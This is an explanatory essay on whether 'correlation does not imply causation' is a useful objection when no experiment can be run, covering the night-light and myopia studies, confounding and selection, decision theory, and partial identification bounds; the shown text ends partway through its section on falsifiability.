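# Acting on Correlation When No Experiment Is Possible: Is "Correlation Does Not Imply Causation" a Useful Objection?

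## What the objection says, and why an experiment would settle it

"Correlation does not imply causation" is a maxim of statistics and a common objection in arguments about evidence. Two things are correlated when they occur together more often, or less often, than they would if they were unrelated. According to the maxim, this alone does not show that one causes the other. Scientists can answer the objection well when they can run an experiment. Parents, doctors, regulators and voters often have only an observational study, which records who was exposed to something and what happened to them, without assigning the exposure. They still have to make a decision, even though the objection applies to every such study.

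In May 1999 Graham Quinn and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a study of 479 children between the ages of 2 and 16. They tested the children's eyes and asked the parents how the bedroom had been lit before the child turned two. Among children who had slept in darkness, 10 per cent were short-sighted, compared with 34 per cent of those who had slept with a night light and 55 per cent of those with a room light on, according to *Lights Out for Night Lights?* (1999). Light was a plausible cause, because chicks reared under constant light develop larger eyes, as The Independent reported at the time, and larger eyes are more prone to short sight. A parent with a lamp in the nursery had to decide that same evening whether to leave it on. In the Los Angeles Times' *Night Lights Linked to Babies’ Nearsightedness*, Quinn advised parents to "turn the light off" if the child is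 happily asleep.

Ten months later two other groups failed to find the link. Zadnik, Jones, Irvin and colleagues (2000), in *Myopia and ambient night-time lighting*, studied 1,220 schoolchildren and found short sight in 20 per cent of those who had slept in the dark, 17 per cent of those with a night light and 22 per cent of those with full lighting. Gwiazda and colleagues, in a letter printed alongside, found short sight in 20 per cent of children both with night lights and without. Both groups noticed that short-sighted parents were more likely to leave a light on. Short sight runs in families, so the parents' short sight could explain both the night light and the child's short sight. Textbooks usually explain the link this way, as does Andrade (2007) in *Confounding*.

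The textbook version doesn't explain the later results, though. If the parents' eyesight had produced the Pennsylvania correlation, it should have produced at least some correlation in the later samples, where short-sighted parents also lit the nursery more, but those samples showed none. The two sets of children probably differed in some other way, and Zadnik's group suggested the difference was that the Pennsylvania children were patients at a specialist eye clinic. In their reply, the original researchers suspected the newer data instead, since parents of short-sighted children might have under-reported their use of night lights after the publicity made them fear it. The National Eye Institute's *Myopia Development and Nighttime Light Exposure in Infancy* (2000) concluded that observational findings need replication before anyone infers a cause from them.

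### Where a correlation can come from

As the Pennsylvania group suspected, light from the lamp may have passed through children's closed eyelids and stimulated their eyes to grow. Smoking and lung cancer is the best-known correlation where the proposed cause proved to be real. The parent wants to know the causal effect, which is how much changing the exposure would change the outcome. In this case, that is how many fewer children would need glasses if their parents switched the light off.

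The supposed effect may also produce the supposed cause, which is called reverse causation. A baby who already sees poorly might settle only with a light on, so the poor eyesight would be the reason for the light. The New Atlantis' *Correlation, Causation, and Confusion* gives the example of older people with active lives, who tend to keep sharper minds. The activity may protect the mind, but there is some evidence that a sharper mind keeps people active.

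The short-sighted parents would be a hidden common cause, an unmeasured factor that influences both the exposure and the outcome and so makes them correlate. Statisticians also call this an unmeasured confounder. Similarly, a barometer falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, so holding the mercury up would not prevent the storm.

Selection is harder to see. The correlation comes from how cases entered the data, and there is no link in the wider population. The New Atlantis suggests that this may have affected some studies of breast implants and connective tissue disease, and an invented example shows how it could. Suppose 10,000 women receive a questionnaire, one in ten has implants, one in ten has the disease, and the two are unrelated. Then 100 women have both, 900 have only implants, 900 have only the disease and 8,100 have neither. Women with both have the most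 reason to reply, so suppose 80 per cent of them do, compared with 20 per cent of women with only one and 10 per cent of women with neither. Of the 260 women with implants who reply, 80 have the disease, which is 31 per cent. Of the 990 without implants who reply, 180 have it, which is 18 per cent. Implants look dangerous, but the whole difference comes from who replied. A clinic sample can mislead in the same way if the families who see a specialist are unusual in both their lighting and their eyes.

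The remaining possibility is that the correlation arose by chance. In every US presidential election from 1936 to 2000, the incumbent party kept the White House if the Washington football team had won its last home game before the election, and lost it if the team had lost. At the usual threshold of statistical significance, about one in twenty unrelated pairs of things will appear correlated by chance, so anyone who tests 1,000 such pairs should expect about 50 to pass.

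A bigger sample reduces only the error due to chance. If selection or a hidden common cause is producing the correlation, a million records will still give the wrong answer, only more precisely. The New Atlantis adds that almost any association in a very large data set is statistically significant, so significance is little evidence of causation.

### What random assignment does

Fifty-five per cent of the children who slept with the room light on were short-sighted. To know what effect the light had, we would need to know how many of those same children would have been short-sighted had they slept in the dark, which nobody can observe. The 10 per cent figure for children who slept in the dark comes from other children, in other families. If the rate among the children with the light on would still have been 55 per cent in the dark, the light had no effect on it, and if it would have been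 30 per cent, the light accounts for 25 percentage points. The data fit both possibilities equally well.

A randomised trial, an experiment in which chance decides who receives the exposure or treatment, gives a fair estimate of the missing number. Suppose 1,000 families take part, and 400 of them include a short-sighted parent. The researchers shuffle the names and give lamps to the first 500. About 200 of the 400 will be in the lamp group, and the number will fall between 185 and 215 in roughly nineteen shuffles out of twenty, because nothing about a parent's eyes can affect the shuffle. The shuffle also tends to balance household income, the mother's diet and even a gene that no one has yet discovered. A single shuffle may leave the groups slightly unbalanced, but these differences average out over many shuffles, and the likely imbalance is smaller in a larger trial.

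Researchers working from observational data can compare like with like, for instance by looking only at families where neither parent is short-sighted. But as Andrade points out, they can do this only for factors they suspected and measured. Shuffling is so valuable because it also deals with factors nobody suspected, such as the undiscovered gene. It rules out reverse causation too, since the shuffle comes before the outcome. A difference between the groups at the end then reflects either the lamp or chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to make. In real trials, however, some families drop out or ignore their instructions, and if the dropouts differ between the groups, selection can again distort the comparison.

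So a trial would settle most of the objector's concerns, but running one may be impossible for several ordinary reasons.

Some trials would be unethical, such as one that assigned teenagers to take up smoking. Others would cost too much, such as one that followed thousands of people on a prescribed diet for decades. For a rare disease, there may be too few patients to enrol, even across many hospitals. Delay can be as bad as expense. The schoolchildren in Zadnik's study had a median age of ten, so a nursery trial with a similarly long follow-up, begun in 1999, would not have produced results until the babies were well into primary school.

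Some events happen only once. Matthew Di Carlo, in the National Education Policy Center's *Causality Rules Everything Around Me*, describes governors who take credit for falling unemployment and school superintendents who take credit for rising test scores. Checking a governor's claim would require seeing the same state in the same years under a different governor. Some policies also apply to a whole society at once. When a central bank changes its interest rate, the change affects everyone in the country, so there is no untreated group for comparison.

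### Two meanings of "imply"

In logic, one statement implies another when the first cannot be true while the second is false. A single counterexample is enough to disprove an implication. The barometer is a counterexample to the claim that correlation implies causation, so the slogan is true in this sense.

In ordinary speech "imply" means something closer to "suggest". Gelman (2014), in *Correlation does not even imply correlation*, printed a letter from a reader, Steve Roth, who called the word "very slippery" and the slogan useless for that reason. Roth's answer to whether correlation implies causation was "Of course it does! (Weakly.)", and a small calculation supports him. Suppose 200 of 1,000 suspected causes are real, so that each has a 20 per cent chance of being real before anyone examines the details of its case. Suppose also that a study finds a correlation for 90 per cent of the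 real causes and 30 per cent of the others. That makes 180 correlations for real causes and 240 for the others, so a suspected cause that shows a correlation now has a 43 per cent chance of being real. The correlation is therefore evidence of causation, though most suspected causes that show one are still not real.

The strength of that evidence depends on how many times more often correlations appear when the proposed cause is real than when it is not. If they still appear for 90 per cent of real causes, but for 80 per cent of the others instead of 30, a correlation raises the probability only from 20 per cent to 22, and the slogan is nearly right in the second sense as well. Some writers think correlations are often this weak as evidence. Gwern, for example, argues that even good correlational research predicts the results of trials poorly. The slogan is therefore usually false as a statement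 about evidence, but how false it is varies a good deal between fields.

### Does correlation imply some cause?

Philosophers have a stronger version of Roth's point, which Hans Reichenbach proposed in a book published posthumously in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes his proposal as follows. Suppose two events A and B happen together more often than independent events would, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). Then A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. If C causes both, it must also "screen off" A from B, meaning that once one knows whether C happened, learning about A gives no further information about B.

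Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady eat at the same restaurants and tend to fall ill on the same nights. Suppose the food is tainted one night in ten, each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 when it is and 0.1 when it is not, and the two illnesses are independent within each kind of night. Each actor is then ill on 17 per cent of nights. If the illnesses were independent overall, both actors would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17, or about 2.9 per cent, of nights, but both are ill on 7.3 per cent. The correlation disappears if we look only at the nights with tainted food, or only at the nights without it.

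*Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation*, an essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning, presents much the same idea without naming Reichenbach. It argues that a correlation has only two possible explanations, coincidence or causation, and that a large enough sample makes coincidence unlikely. For example, ice cream sales go up and down with violent crime. Ice cream does not make people violent, but hot weather drives both, so the two are causally linked through the weather. A footnote explains that the essay uses "imply" in the empirical sense, as a matter of evidence.

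The author had asked for counterexamples, and one commenter supplied some good ones. A random walk is a quantity that changes by a random amount each period. Two unrelated random walks can easily show a correlation stronger than 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and collecting more data does not help. In a simpler example, the Moon is slowly moving away from the Earth while the Andromeda galaxy is approaching the Milky Way, so the two distances have a strong negative correlation but no causal connection. The philosopher Elliott Sober had already given a more everyday example, in which sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both been rising for centuries.

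The usual calculation overcounts the evidence in all of these cases. It treats a hundred annual sea levels as a hundred independent pieces of evidence, but they amount to far fewer, because each year's level starts from the previous year's. One remedy statisticians use is to compare the yearly changes instead of the levels, and check whether sea level rose unusually fast in the same years that bread prices did.

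The essay's author agreed that "the broadest version of this is false" and narrowed the claim to correlations that survive a proper analysis. The author also withdrew the original claim that confidence in a causal link equals one minus the p-value. The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if there were really none, not the probability that there is none. The author admitted that the narrowed claim was "a bit less exciting" because nobody has a complete checklist for doing the statistics right.

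Reichenbach's principle also faces counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Sober that bread prices and sea levels were correlated only in the sample and had no true probabilistic correlation, but adds that this defence may exclude too much. An actor who is ill tonight is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so the theatre troupe's illnesses also form a time series, and the defence would exclude them too. In an earlier entry in the same encyclopedia, also called *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, Frank Arntzenius lists further failures, including some in quantum mechanics, and finds no agreement on when the principle holds. Selection can also produce correlations that the principle doesn't account for. Among the questionnaire replies, the implants and the disease are correlated even though neither causes the other and they have no common cause.

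The principle is still a good guide for ordinary data that is handled carefully, but it is of little use to the parent. The lamp and the glasses could be causally connected only through the parents' eyes, in which case switching off the lamp would achieve nothing. A person about to act needs to know whether the thing they can change causes the thing they care about. One of the essay's commenters had always taken the slogan to be about that specific causal link, and on that reading there is little conflict between the slogan and the essay.

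### The slogan and the quarrel over it

The slogan is about as old as the modern statistics of correlation. Karl Pearson gave correlation its modern mathematical form in the 1890s, and the journalist Daniel Engber, writing in Slate in 2012, traced the first printed uses of "correlation is not causation" to the same decade. Pearson himself was inconsistent. *The Grammar of Science*, his major work on method, described a very high correlation as passing over into causation, yet a footnote to the 1900 edition warned that a link between skin colour and smallpox in a mixed African population might reflect who had been vaccinated. A reviewer in Science that year objected to the claim about high correlation and wrote that "correlation does not imply causation, though the converse is no doubt true enough".

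Causation does not imply correlation either. The New Atlantis retells an example, attributed to the economist Milton Friedman, in which a thermostat keeps a house at a steady temperature by having the furnace burn more oil on cold days. The oil heats the house, but the amount burned is not correlated with the temperature indoors.

The phrase spread through print from the 1960s, and much faster with the internet. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, used the same reasoning against the link between smoking and lung cancer. By the time Engber wrote, people were using the phrase automatically. Engber's example was a Missouri study that found students with signs of depression used the internet differently from their classmates, sending more email and sharing more files. Readers on many sites posted the slogan beneath the news and considered the matter closed. Engber did not dispute that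 the correlation cannot show whether the email causes the sadness, the sadness causes the email, or something else causes both. But Engber wrote that "it sure as hell provides a hint", a line Boing Boing (2012) quoted, and complained that people used the slogan to avoid following up the hint.

A few months later, Said (2013) replied on behalf of the people Engber was mocking, in *In defense of correlation/causation blowhards*. Said grants that every scientist knows the slogan, but argues that they fail to apply it consistently. A research group acknowledges the limits of its study one day and the next day argues for a policy that makes sense only if the link is causal. More often, the group runs another study of the same kind, because a survey of eating habits is much easier than a long trial. Said thinks this is why fifty years of nutrition science had not settled whether saturated fat is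 harmful, and why the debate about class sizes was so confused.

Said's charge is fair at least sometimes. A contributor to a BMJ blog describes a paper on parents whose children had gone to college. The paper suggested that the children's education could lengthen the parents' lives, perhaps through more flexible jobs or greater comfort with the internet. Families differ in many other ways that could produce the same pattern, so "correlation does not imply causation" would have been a useful objection.

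Nobody knows which mistake does more harm. Di Carlo thinks careless causal claims do more damage to policy debate in a day than misuse of the slogan does in months. deBoer worries that dismissing correlations is the greater obstacle to knowledge. Neither offers a count, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one. The two sides also have different people in mind, and both kinds exist. Engber is describing a reader who stops thinking, and Said a researcher who has stopped doubting.

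As a remedy, Said proposes spending less on easy correlational studies and more on trials. That seems right for class sizes, since a school can assign pupils by lottery. But it doesn't help someone whose question no trial can answer, or who would get the result years too late. Lawsuits over chemicals often have this problem. The New Atlantis notes that a defendant can use the slogan as "a general-purpose tool for neutralizing causal claims", and that the argument soon becomes one about who bears the burden of proof.

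## Does the decision depend on a cause at all?

Some decisions need only a forecast, and for those the objection is true but irrelevant. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two policymakers. One sees clouds and has to decide whether to carry an umbrella to work, while the other faces a drought and has to decide whether to invest in a rain dance. Suppose the first would pay £1 to avoid carrying the umbrella and £5 to avoid a soaking. The umbrella is then worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 20 per cent, whatever causes the rain. The second policymaker needs to know whether dancing brings rain. A record of showers that followed dances would not show that, since people may dance when clouds are already gathering.

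The paper also gives the distinction as a formula. Call the act X, the outcome Y and the payoff π, which depends on both. A small change in the act changes the payoff by

∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X).

Here ∂π/∂X is the act's direct payoff. An umbrella's direct payoff depends on the weather, so estimating it requires a forecast of Y. The term ∂Y/∂X is the act's causal effect on the outcome. An umbrella has no effect on the rain, so ∂Y/∂X is zero and only the forecast matters. A rain dance, leaving aside its cost, is worth something only if it brings rain, so the decision depends entirely on ∂Y/∂X. One can therefore classify a decision by asking whether the act is supposed to change the outcome being forecast.

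Whether a correlation is enough to act on depends on the decision. Suppose 800 people catch an infection, half of them mildly and half severely, and that 90 per cent of the mild cases and 50 per cent of the severe ones recover with or without treatment. Doctors give a new drug to 300 of the mild patients and 100 of the severe ones. Of the 400 who take it, 320 (80 per cent) recover, compared with 240 (60 per cent) of the 400 who don't. An insurer setting premiums for sick pay can use these figures as they stand, because patients on the drug recover more often and will cost less to cover. The same figures would badly mislead a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug, because it has no effect on recovery.

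Forecasts alone can be worth a lot of money. Kleinberg and colleagues studied hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the American public insurance programme for the elderly. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who dies within the year. Of 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010, 4.2 per cent died between one and twelve months later. The researchers used 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims to forecast which patients these would be. Among the 1 per cent with the highest forecast risk, about 44 per cent died in that period, according to the paper's table. (The text gives 56 per cent, but only the table's figure fits the other totals.) We can tell that a new joint did these patients little good without knowing why they died.

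### Why causal questions come back

Even the surgery forecast relied on some causal assumptions. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself may have caused some of them. They also had to consider whether the riskiest patients might gain the most from a new joint while they lived. To check, they compared earlier visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections, and found no significant difference by forecast risk. The forecast alone also can't determine whether to reallocate operations, because doing so has both benefits and harms. Giving the riskiest tenth of operations to healthier patients would, by the paper's estimate, avert 10,512 futile procedures but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

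The sick-pay insurer has a different problem, because its forecast works only as long as doctors keep prescribing the drug in the same way. If the 80 per cent recovery rate leads them to give the drug to everyone, 560 of the 800 patients on it will recover, or 70 per cent. The insurer will then have to pay for 30 in every 100 patients on the drug, when it expected to pay for 20. A discount for patients who take the drug could have much the same result, since patients with severe cases would then ask for the drug too. Kleinberg and colleagues mention that people may similarly change their behaviour when police and regulators change how they choose whom to monitor.

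A forecast can fail because conditions change, even if nobody responds to it. A barometer falls when carried up a mountain, even if no storm is coming, and only someone who knows why it falls would expect the forecast to fail there. Similarly, an optician who used the Pennsylvania study's night-light figures to plan for ordinary schoolchildren would have expected far more short sight among those who had slept with a room light on than Zadnik's group found. The optician can use the correlation even if the lamp isn't the cause, as long as it holds among the children who will come to the shop.

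Earlier decisions sometimes prevent the collection of data that a forecast needs. A judge deciding whom to release before trial wants to know who would commit a crime if released, but court records can show this only for defendants whom other judges released. How the jailed defendants would have behaved is a causal question because it concerns what would have happened under a different decision. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, therefore includes "unbiased decision counterfactuals" in what users of such forecasts must construct.

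### How accurate the estimate has to be

Even when a decision depends on a cause, the person deciding may not need to know the size of the effect. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) considers a firm that wants to send an offer only to customers whose chance of buying would rise by at least 1 percentage point as a result. Suppose the true effect for one customer is 3 points. An estimate of 10 points is off by 7, but it leads the firm to send the offer, which is the right choice. An estimate of 0.5 points is off by only 2.5, but it leads the firm to withhold the offer, which is the wrong choice.

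For the same reason, a hidden common cause doesn't always lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the firm could run a small trial whose estimates would be right on average but have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. About one such trial in five would give a figure below 1 and lead to the wrong choice. The firm also has years of sales records. A hidden common cause lowers the estimates from these records, so they centre on 2 points instead of 3, but there are so many records that the standard deviation is only 0.4. These estimates would lead to the wrong choice less than once in a hundred times. If a larger bias centred them on 0.8 points, they would lead to the wrong choice about seven times in ten, and adding more records would make that more likely.

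Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that a firm can sometimes choose well without estimating effects. They used data from Criteo, an advertising platform that had randomly decided whether to show an advertisement to each of nearly 14 million people. One model estimated how much the advertisement changed each person's chance of buying. The other predicted only who would buy without seeing it, but was at least as good at identifying the people whom the advertisement would sway. In these data, the traits that predicted buying also predicted a response to the advertisement, and buying was easier to predict than the response. The same approach has done badly in customer retention, where a firm also has to allow for customers on whom its offer has a negative effect.

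An objector who shows that an estimate is biased therefore still has to argue that the bias is big enough to change the choice. That demand is fair, but observational data alone can't show how big the bias is. A firm can check by trying its policy on a random sample of customers, as Fernández-Loría and Provost recommend, but that option isn't available to someone who can't run an experiment.

### Signs and causes

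Some philosophers deny that rational choice has to mention causes at all. Both sides of this dispute usually tell people to maximise expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. They disagree about which probability to use. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the two formulas for an act A and possible states of the world S:

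- Evidential decision theory: the sum of P(S given A) × value of (S and A)
- Causal decision theory: the sum of P(S) × value of (S and A), where each S includes the facts about what causes what, which the act cannot change

An act is a good choice on the evidential theory if it is a sign of a good result, but on the causal theory only if it would help to bring one about.

The theories disagree about an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Fisher suggested that a gene might do the same in the real world. Suppose half of the people with the lesion get cancer, whether or not they smoke, and nobody else gets it. In a population of 1,000, the figures might be as follows.

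| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Have the lesion | 120 | 80 |
| Do not have it | 80 | 720 |
| Get cancer | 60 | 40 |

Of the smokers, 30 per cent get cancer, compared with 5 per cent of the non-smokers. Suppose Susan would get 10 units of pleasure from smoking and would lose 1,000 from cancer. On the evidential theory, smoking scores 10 − (0.30 × 1,000) = −290 and abstaining scores −(0.05 × 1,000) = −50, so Susan should abstain. On the causal theory, Susan has a one in five chance of having the lesion and so a 10 per cent risk of cancer, whatever she does. Smoking scores −90 and abstaining −100, so Susan should smoke. A different chance of having the lesion would change both scores equally, so smoking would still be 10 units ahead.

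In *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, Lewis (1988) complained that the evidential theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news". Abstaining would give Susan better news about the lesion but would not remove it.

Under causal decision theory, a correlation that might be causal can still be a reason to act. In *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972, Stalnaker (1980) describes a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a shared genetic disposition explains the correlation. With Susan's figures, smoking would raise the risk of cancer by 25 percentage points if the whole correlation were causal and by nothing if none of it were. If she shared his uncertainty, the expected increase would be 12.5 points, an expected loss of 125 units, compared with 10 units of pleasure from smoking. She should then give up smoking, as she should at any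 probability of causation above the action threshold, which is 4 per cent in this example. Most people who have a correlation and no experiment are in this position because, unlike Susan at first, they don't know that the link is not causal.

The case for the evidential theory rests largely on Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, taking one box has an evidential score of $900,000 and taking both has a score of $101,000. On the causal theory you should take both, because the million is already there or not, and taking both gets you an extra $1,000 either way. Defenders of the evidential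 theory point out that people who take one box end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists reply that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality.

### The tickle reply

Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey defended the evidential theory by denying that it gives bad advice in such cases. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to, and Susan can notice a craving, or "tickle", before she decides. Suppose 150 of the 200 people with the lesion have the craving, as do 100 of the 800 without it. In both groups, 80 per cent of those with the craving smoke and nobody without it does, which gives the figures in the table. The lesion is then present in 120 of the 200 people who have the craving and smoke, and in 30 of the 50 who have it and abstain. Both proportions are 60 per cent, so once Susan has noticed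 the craving, she learns nothing more about the lesion from deciding to smoke. The evidential scores become −290 for smoking and −300 for abstaining, so smoking is the better choice on both theories.

Susan is applying to herself the statistician's method of comparing like with like. A short-sighted parent can reason the same way about the lamp. The parent already knows that the child may have inherited short sight, and switching off the lamp is no evidence that the child hasn't. On either theory, the correlation gives this parent a reason to switch off the lamp only if it also holds among families with short-sighted parents.

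The reply assumes that people know their own desires and act on them. Lewis and John Pollock objected that some people do neither, and that a theory of rational choice should guide them too. Paul Horwich added that someone might know their desires but not how those desires produce the choice, so the choice could still be informative. For example, if the lesion also weakened Susan's resolve, giving in to the craving would be further evidence that she has the lesion. Eells answered with a version in which Susan keeps updating her beliefs while deliberating. Howard Sobel argued that the theories still don't agree in every case, and that where the evidential theory leads to the right choice, it does so for the wrong reasons. Huttegger's more recent model brings the theories closer, but they can still conflict when people expect not to be fully effective as agents.

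Causal decision theory also faces a troublesome lesion case, devised by Andy Egan and described in the LessWrong post *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*. A rare gene makes people smoke and also makes smoking cause cancer in those who have it. Because the gene is rare, Susan initially thinks smoking is probably safe, so on the causal theory she should smoke. But nearly everyone who smokes has the gene, so her decision to smoke is evidence that smoking will be deadly for her. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) replies that such cases add nothing to whatever argument Newcomb's problem already provides against the theory.

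Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, doubt that Newcomb's problem can refute the evidential theory, because some rival theories also recommend taking one box without managing the news. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes one such theory, which evaluates the procedure that produces a choice instead of the single act. On this theory, one should take one box because the predictor's forecast depends on that procedure, but one may smoke because the lesion does not. Isaacs and Levinstein offer a new case in which a prisoner can pay a dollar to make a warning light less informative, though a coin toss has already decided the prisoner's fate. They argue that the prisoner should pay according to the evidential theory, but concede that the calculation depends on a disputed view of how to reason after possible memory loss.

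Lewis accepted that evidential reasoning works "when the causal relations are right for it, as they very often are". But someone with only a correlation usually doesn't know whether those relations are right in a particular case.

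## Is the objection unfalsifiable when no experiment can be run?

An objector can exploit that uncertainty indefinitely. *Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation* complains that people have used the slogan to dismiss evidence when they should have been designing experiments. Where no experiment is possible, the complaint becomes a more serious charge:

1. For any correlation, someone can imagine a hidden common cause that would produce it.
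2. Only an experiment could exclude every such cause.
3. Nobody can run an experiment in this case.
4. So no finding could ever answer the objector.

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation could show it to be false. If the objection is unfalsifiable, it applies equally to good and bad evidence, and someone making a decision could reasonably ignore it.

### Two explanations of one table

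Suppose researchers follow 1,000 people, half of whom work with a certain chemical, and get these results.

| | Exposed | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fell ill | 300 | 100 |
| Stayed well | 200 | 400 |

The risk of illness is 60 per cent among the exposed and 20 per cent among the unexposed. Dividing 60 by 20 gives a relative risk of 3.

The chemical may be the cause. If it raises everyone's risk from 20 per cent to 60, this is the table we would expect.

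But the chemical may also be harmless. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people grew up poor, and nobody recorded it. Their poverty gave them a 60 per cent risk of illness and so little choice of work that they all took jobs handling the chemical. The other 500 had a 20 per cent risk and took other jobs. This hidden common cause would produce exactly the same table.

The two explanations imply different results if people's jobs changed. If everyone worked with the chemical, 60 per cent would fall ill if the chemical is the cause, but the figure would stay at 40 per cent if childhood poverty is the cause. A ban would prevent 200 of the 400 illnesses if the chemical is the cause and none if it isn't. As with any hidden common cause, more records of the same kind won't show which explanation is right.

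A less tidy hidden cause would also fit the figures. Suppose three-quarters of the people who grew up poor handle the chemical, and a quarter of everyone else does. Suppose also that 80 per cent of those who grew up poor fall ill, whether or not they handle the chemical, and nobody else does. That again gives 300 illnesses among the exposed and 100 among the others. Many explanations in which the chemical causes some of the illnesses and poverty causes the rest would fit too. So the charge is right that someone can always imagine a hidden common cause.

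### What the table can prove by itself

In 1990 the economist Charles Manski published a method for working out what such data can prove without assuming anything about why some people were exposed and others were not. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) gives the general derivation, but the calculation for this table takes only simple arithmetic.

In the first case, everyone works with the chemical. Of the 500 people who already do, 300 would be ill. Nobody knows how many of the other 500 would fall ill, so the total could be anywhere from 300 to 800, or 30 to 80 per cent of the population.

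If nobody worked with it, 100 of the 500 people who already don't would still become ill, and so would anywhere from none to all of the other 500. In total, between 10 and 60 per cent of the 1,000 people would become ill.

The causal effect is the difference between the illness rates in these two imaginary populations. It can be as low as 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 or as high as 0.80 − 0.10 = +0.70. The table is therefore consistent with the chemical doing anything from cutting the illness rate by 30 percentage points to raising it by 70.

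The general formula shows why the answer is always so vague. Let e be the share of people who were exposed, p₁ the risk among them and p₀ the risk among the others. The effect lies between

−[e(1 − p₁) + (1 − e)p₀] and e·p₁ + (1 − e)(1 − p₀).

The expression in square brackets is the share of people who were exposed and stayed well, or were unexposed and fell ill. There are 300 of them here, and the chemical might protect them all. The other expression is the share who were exposed and fell ill, or were unexposed and stayed well, and the chemical might harm all 700 of them. Neither share can be negative, so the range always includes zero. Together the shares make up the whole population, so the range is always 1 wide.

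Before anyone collects data, the effect could be anything from −1 to +1. The table halves that range, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out, but it can never exclude an effect of zero, because each person's outcome might have been the same whether or not they worked with the chemical. Even if all 500 exposed people had fallen ill and all the others had stayed well, the range would be 0 to +1. In Molinari's words, "the data alone are silent on the sign" of the effect. The objection is therefore right about what data alone can prove.

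People rarely have data alone, though. Molinari recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range. If we assume the chemical never protects anyone from the illness, the lower end rises from −0.3 to 0 and the upper end stays at +0.7.

A different kind of assumption can rule out an effect of zero. Suppose the 1,000 people live in two towns of 500. In the factory town 450 people handle the chemical, and in the market town 50 do. In both towns 60 per cent of those who handle it fall ill, and 20 per cent of the others. Now assume that the people of the two towns would be equally healthy under the same conditions. If everyone in the factory town handled the chemical, between 270 and 320 of them would fall ill, or 54 to 64 per cent. If nobody in the market town did, between 90 and 140 would fall ill, or 18 to 28 per cent. The chemical must then raise the illness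 rate by between 26 and 46 percentage points. If it did nothing, two towns that were otherwise alike should have had about the same number of ill people, but 280 fell ill in the factory town and 120 in the market town.

An objector can still reply that the factory town is probably poorer. That is a much better objection than the slogan, because it disputes a particular assumption and anyone can look up the two towns' wages. Sometimes the data can refute such an assumption. If the ranges calculated from the two towns did not overlap, the towns could not be alike in the way the calculation requires.

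### Trials also rest on assumptions

If the figures in the table had come from a randomised trial, Manski's calculation would still give −0.3 to +0.7, because it doesn't use information about how people came to be exposed. In a trial, we know that exposure was assigned at random. If the chemical did nothing, random assignment would almost never split the 400 people who fell ill 300 to 100 between the exposed and unexposed groups.

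For this reason ep-ology, an epidemiology blog, objects to the common claim that observational studies show only correlation while trials show causation. A trial also compares different people, so it shows a correlation. According to the blog, randomising rules out systematic differences between the groups, which are only one of many possible explanations other than causation.

Dropouts are another. Suppose 5 per cent of each group leave the trial, and the rates among the people who stay are 60 and 20 per cent. If we assume nothing about the people who left, the effect is between 33 and 43 percentage points. If 30 per cent of each group leave, it is between −2 and +58, and the trial by itself no longer proves that the chemical does any harm. Few people would take the bottom of that range seriously, because it requires every lost member of the exposed group to have stayed well and every lost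 member of the other group to have fallen ill. But dismissing it means judging a rival explanation improbable, and readers of observational studies have to make the same kind of judgement.

Some correlations are convincing without any experiment. The blog's example is a person who suffers a head injury at about the same time as a car crash. The timing may be a coincidence, or the injury may have come first and caused the crash, but both are very unlikely given all the minutes in which people have neither a crash nor a head injury.

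The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that experiments in physics don't rule out every rival theory either. *Physical Theory and Experiment* discusses Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water, but according to Duhem, this showed only that at least one of Newton's assumptions was wrong. Physicists determined to keep the projectiles could have changed another assumption instead. An experiment also can't prove a theory by eliminating its rivals, because a physicist, unlike a geometer, can never be sure of having listed them all.

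An experiment makes most hidden rival explanations very improbable but does not exclude all of them, and observations together with a credible assumption can sometimes do the same. People who call the objection unfalsifiable are wrong to suppose that an experiment would exclude every rival. Someone who demands that a study exclude every conceivable rival is asking for something no study has done.

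### Which claims have to be falsifiable

"Correlation does not imply causation" is true as a point of logic, so it is not a flaw that observations can't refute it. The philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability famous, proposed it as a way to tell scientific theories from other kinds of statement. Falsifiability applies to the rival explanations that the slogan stands for.

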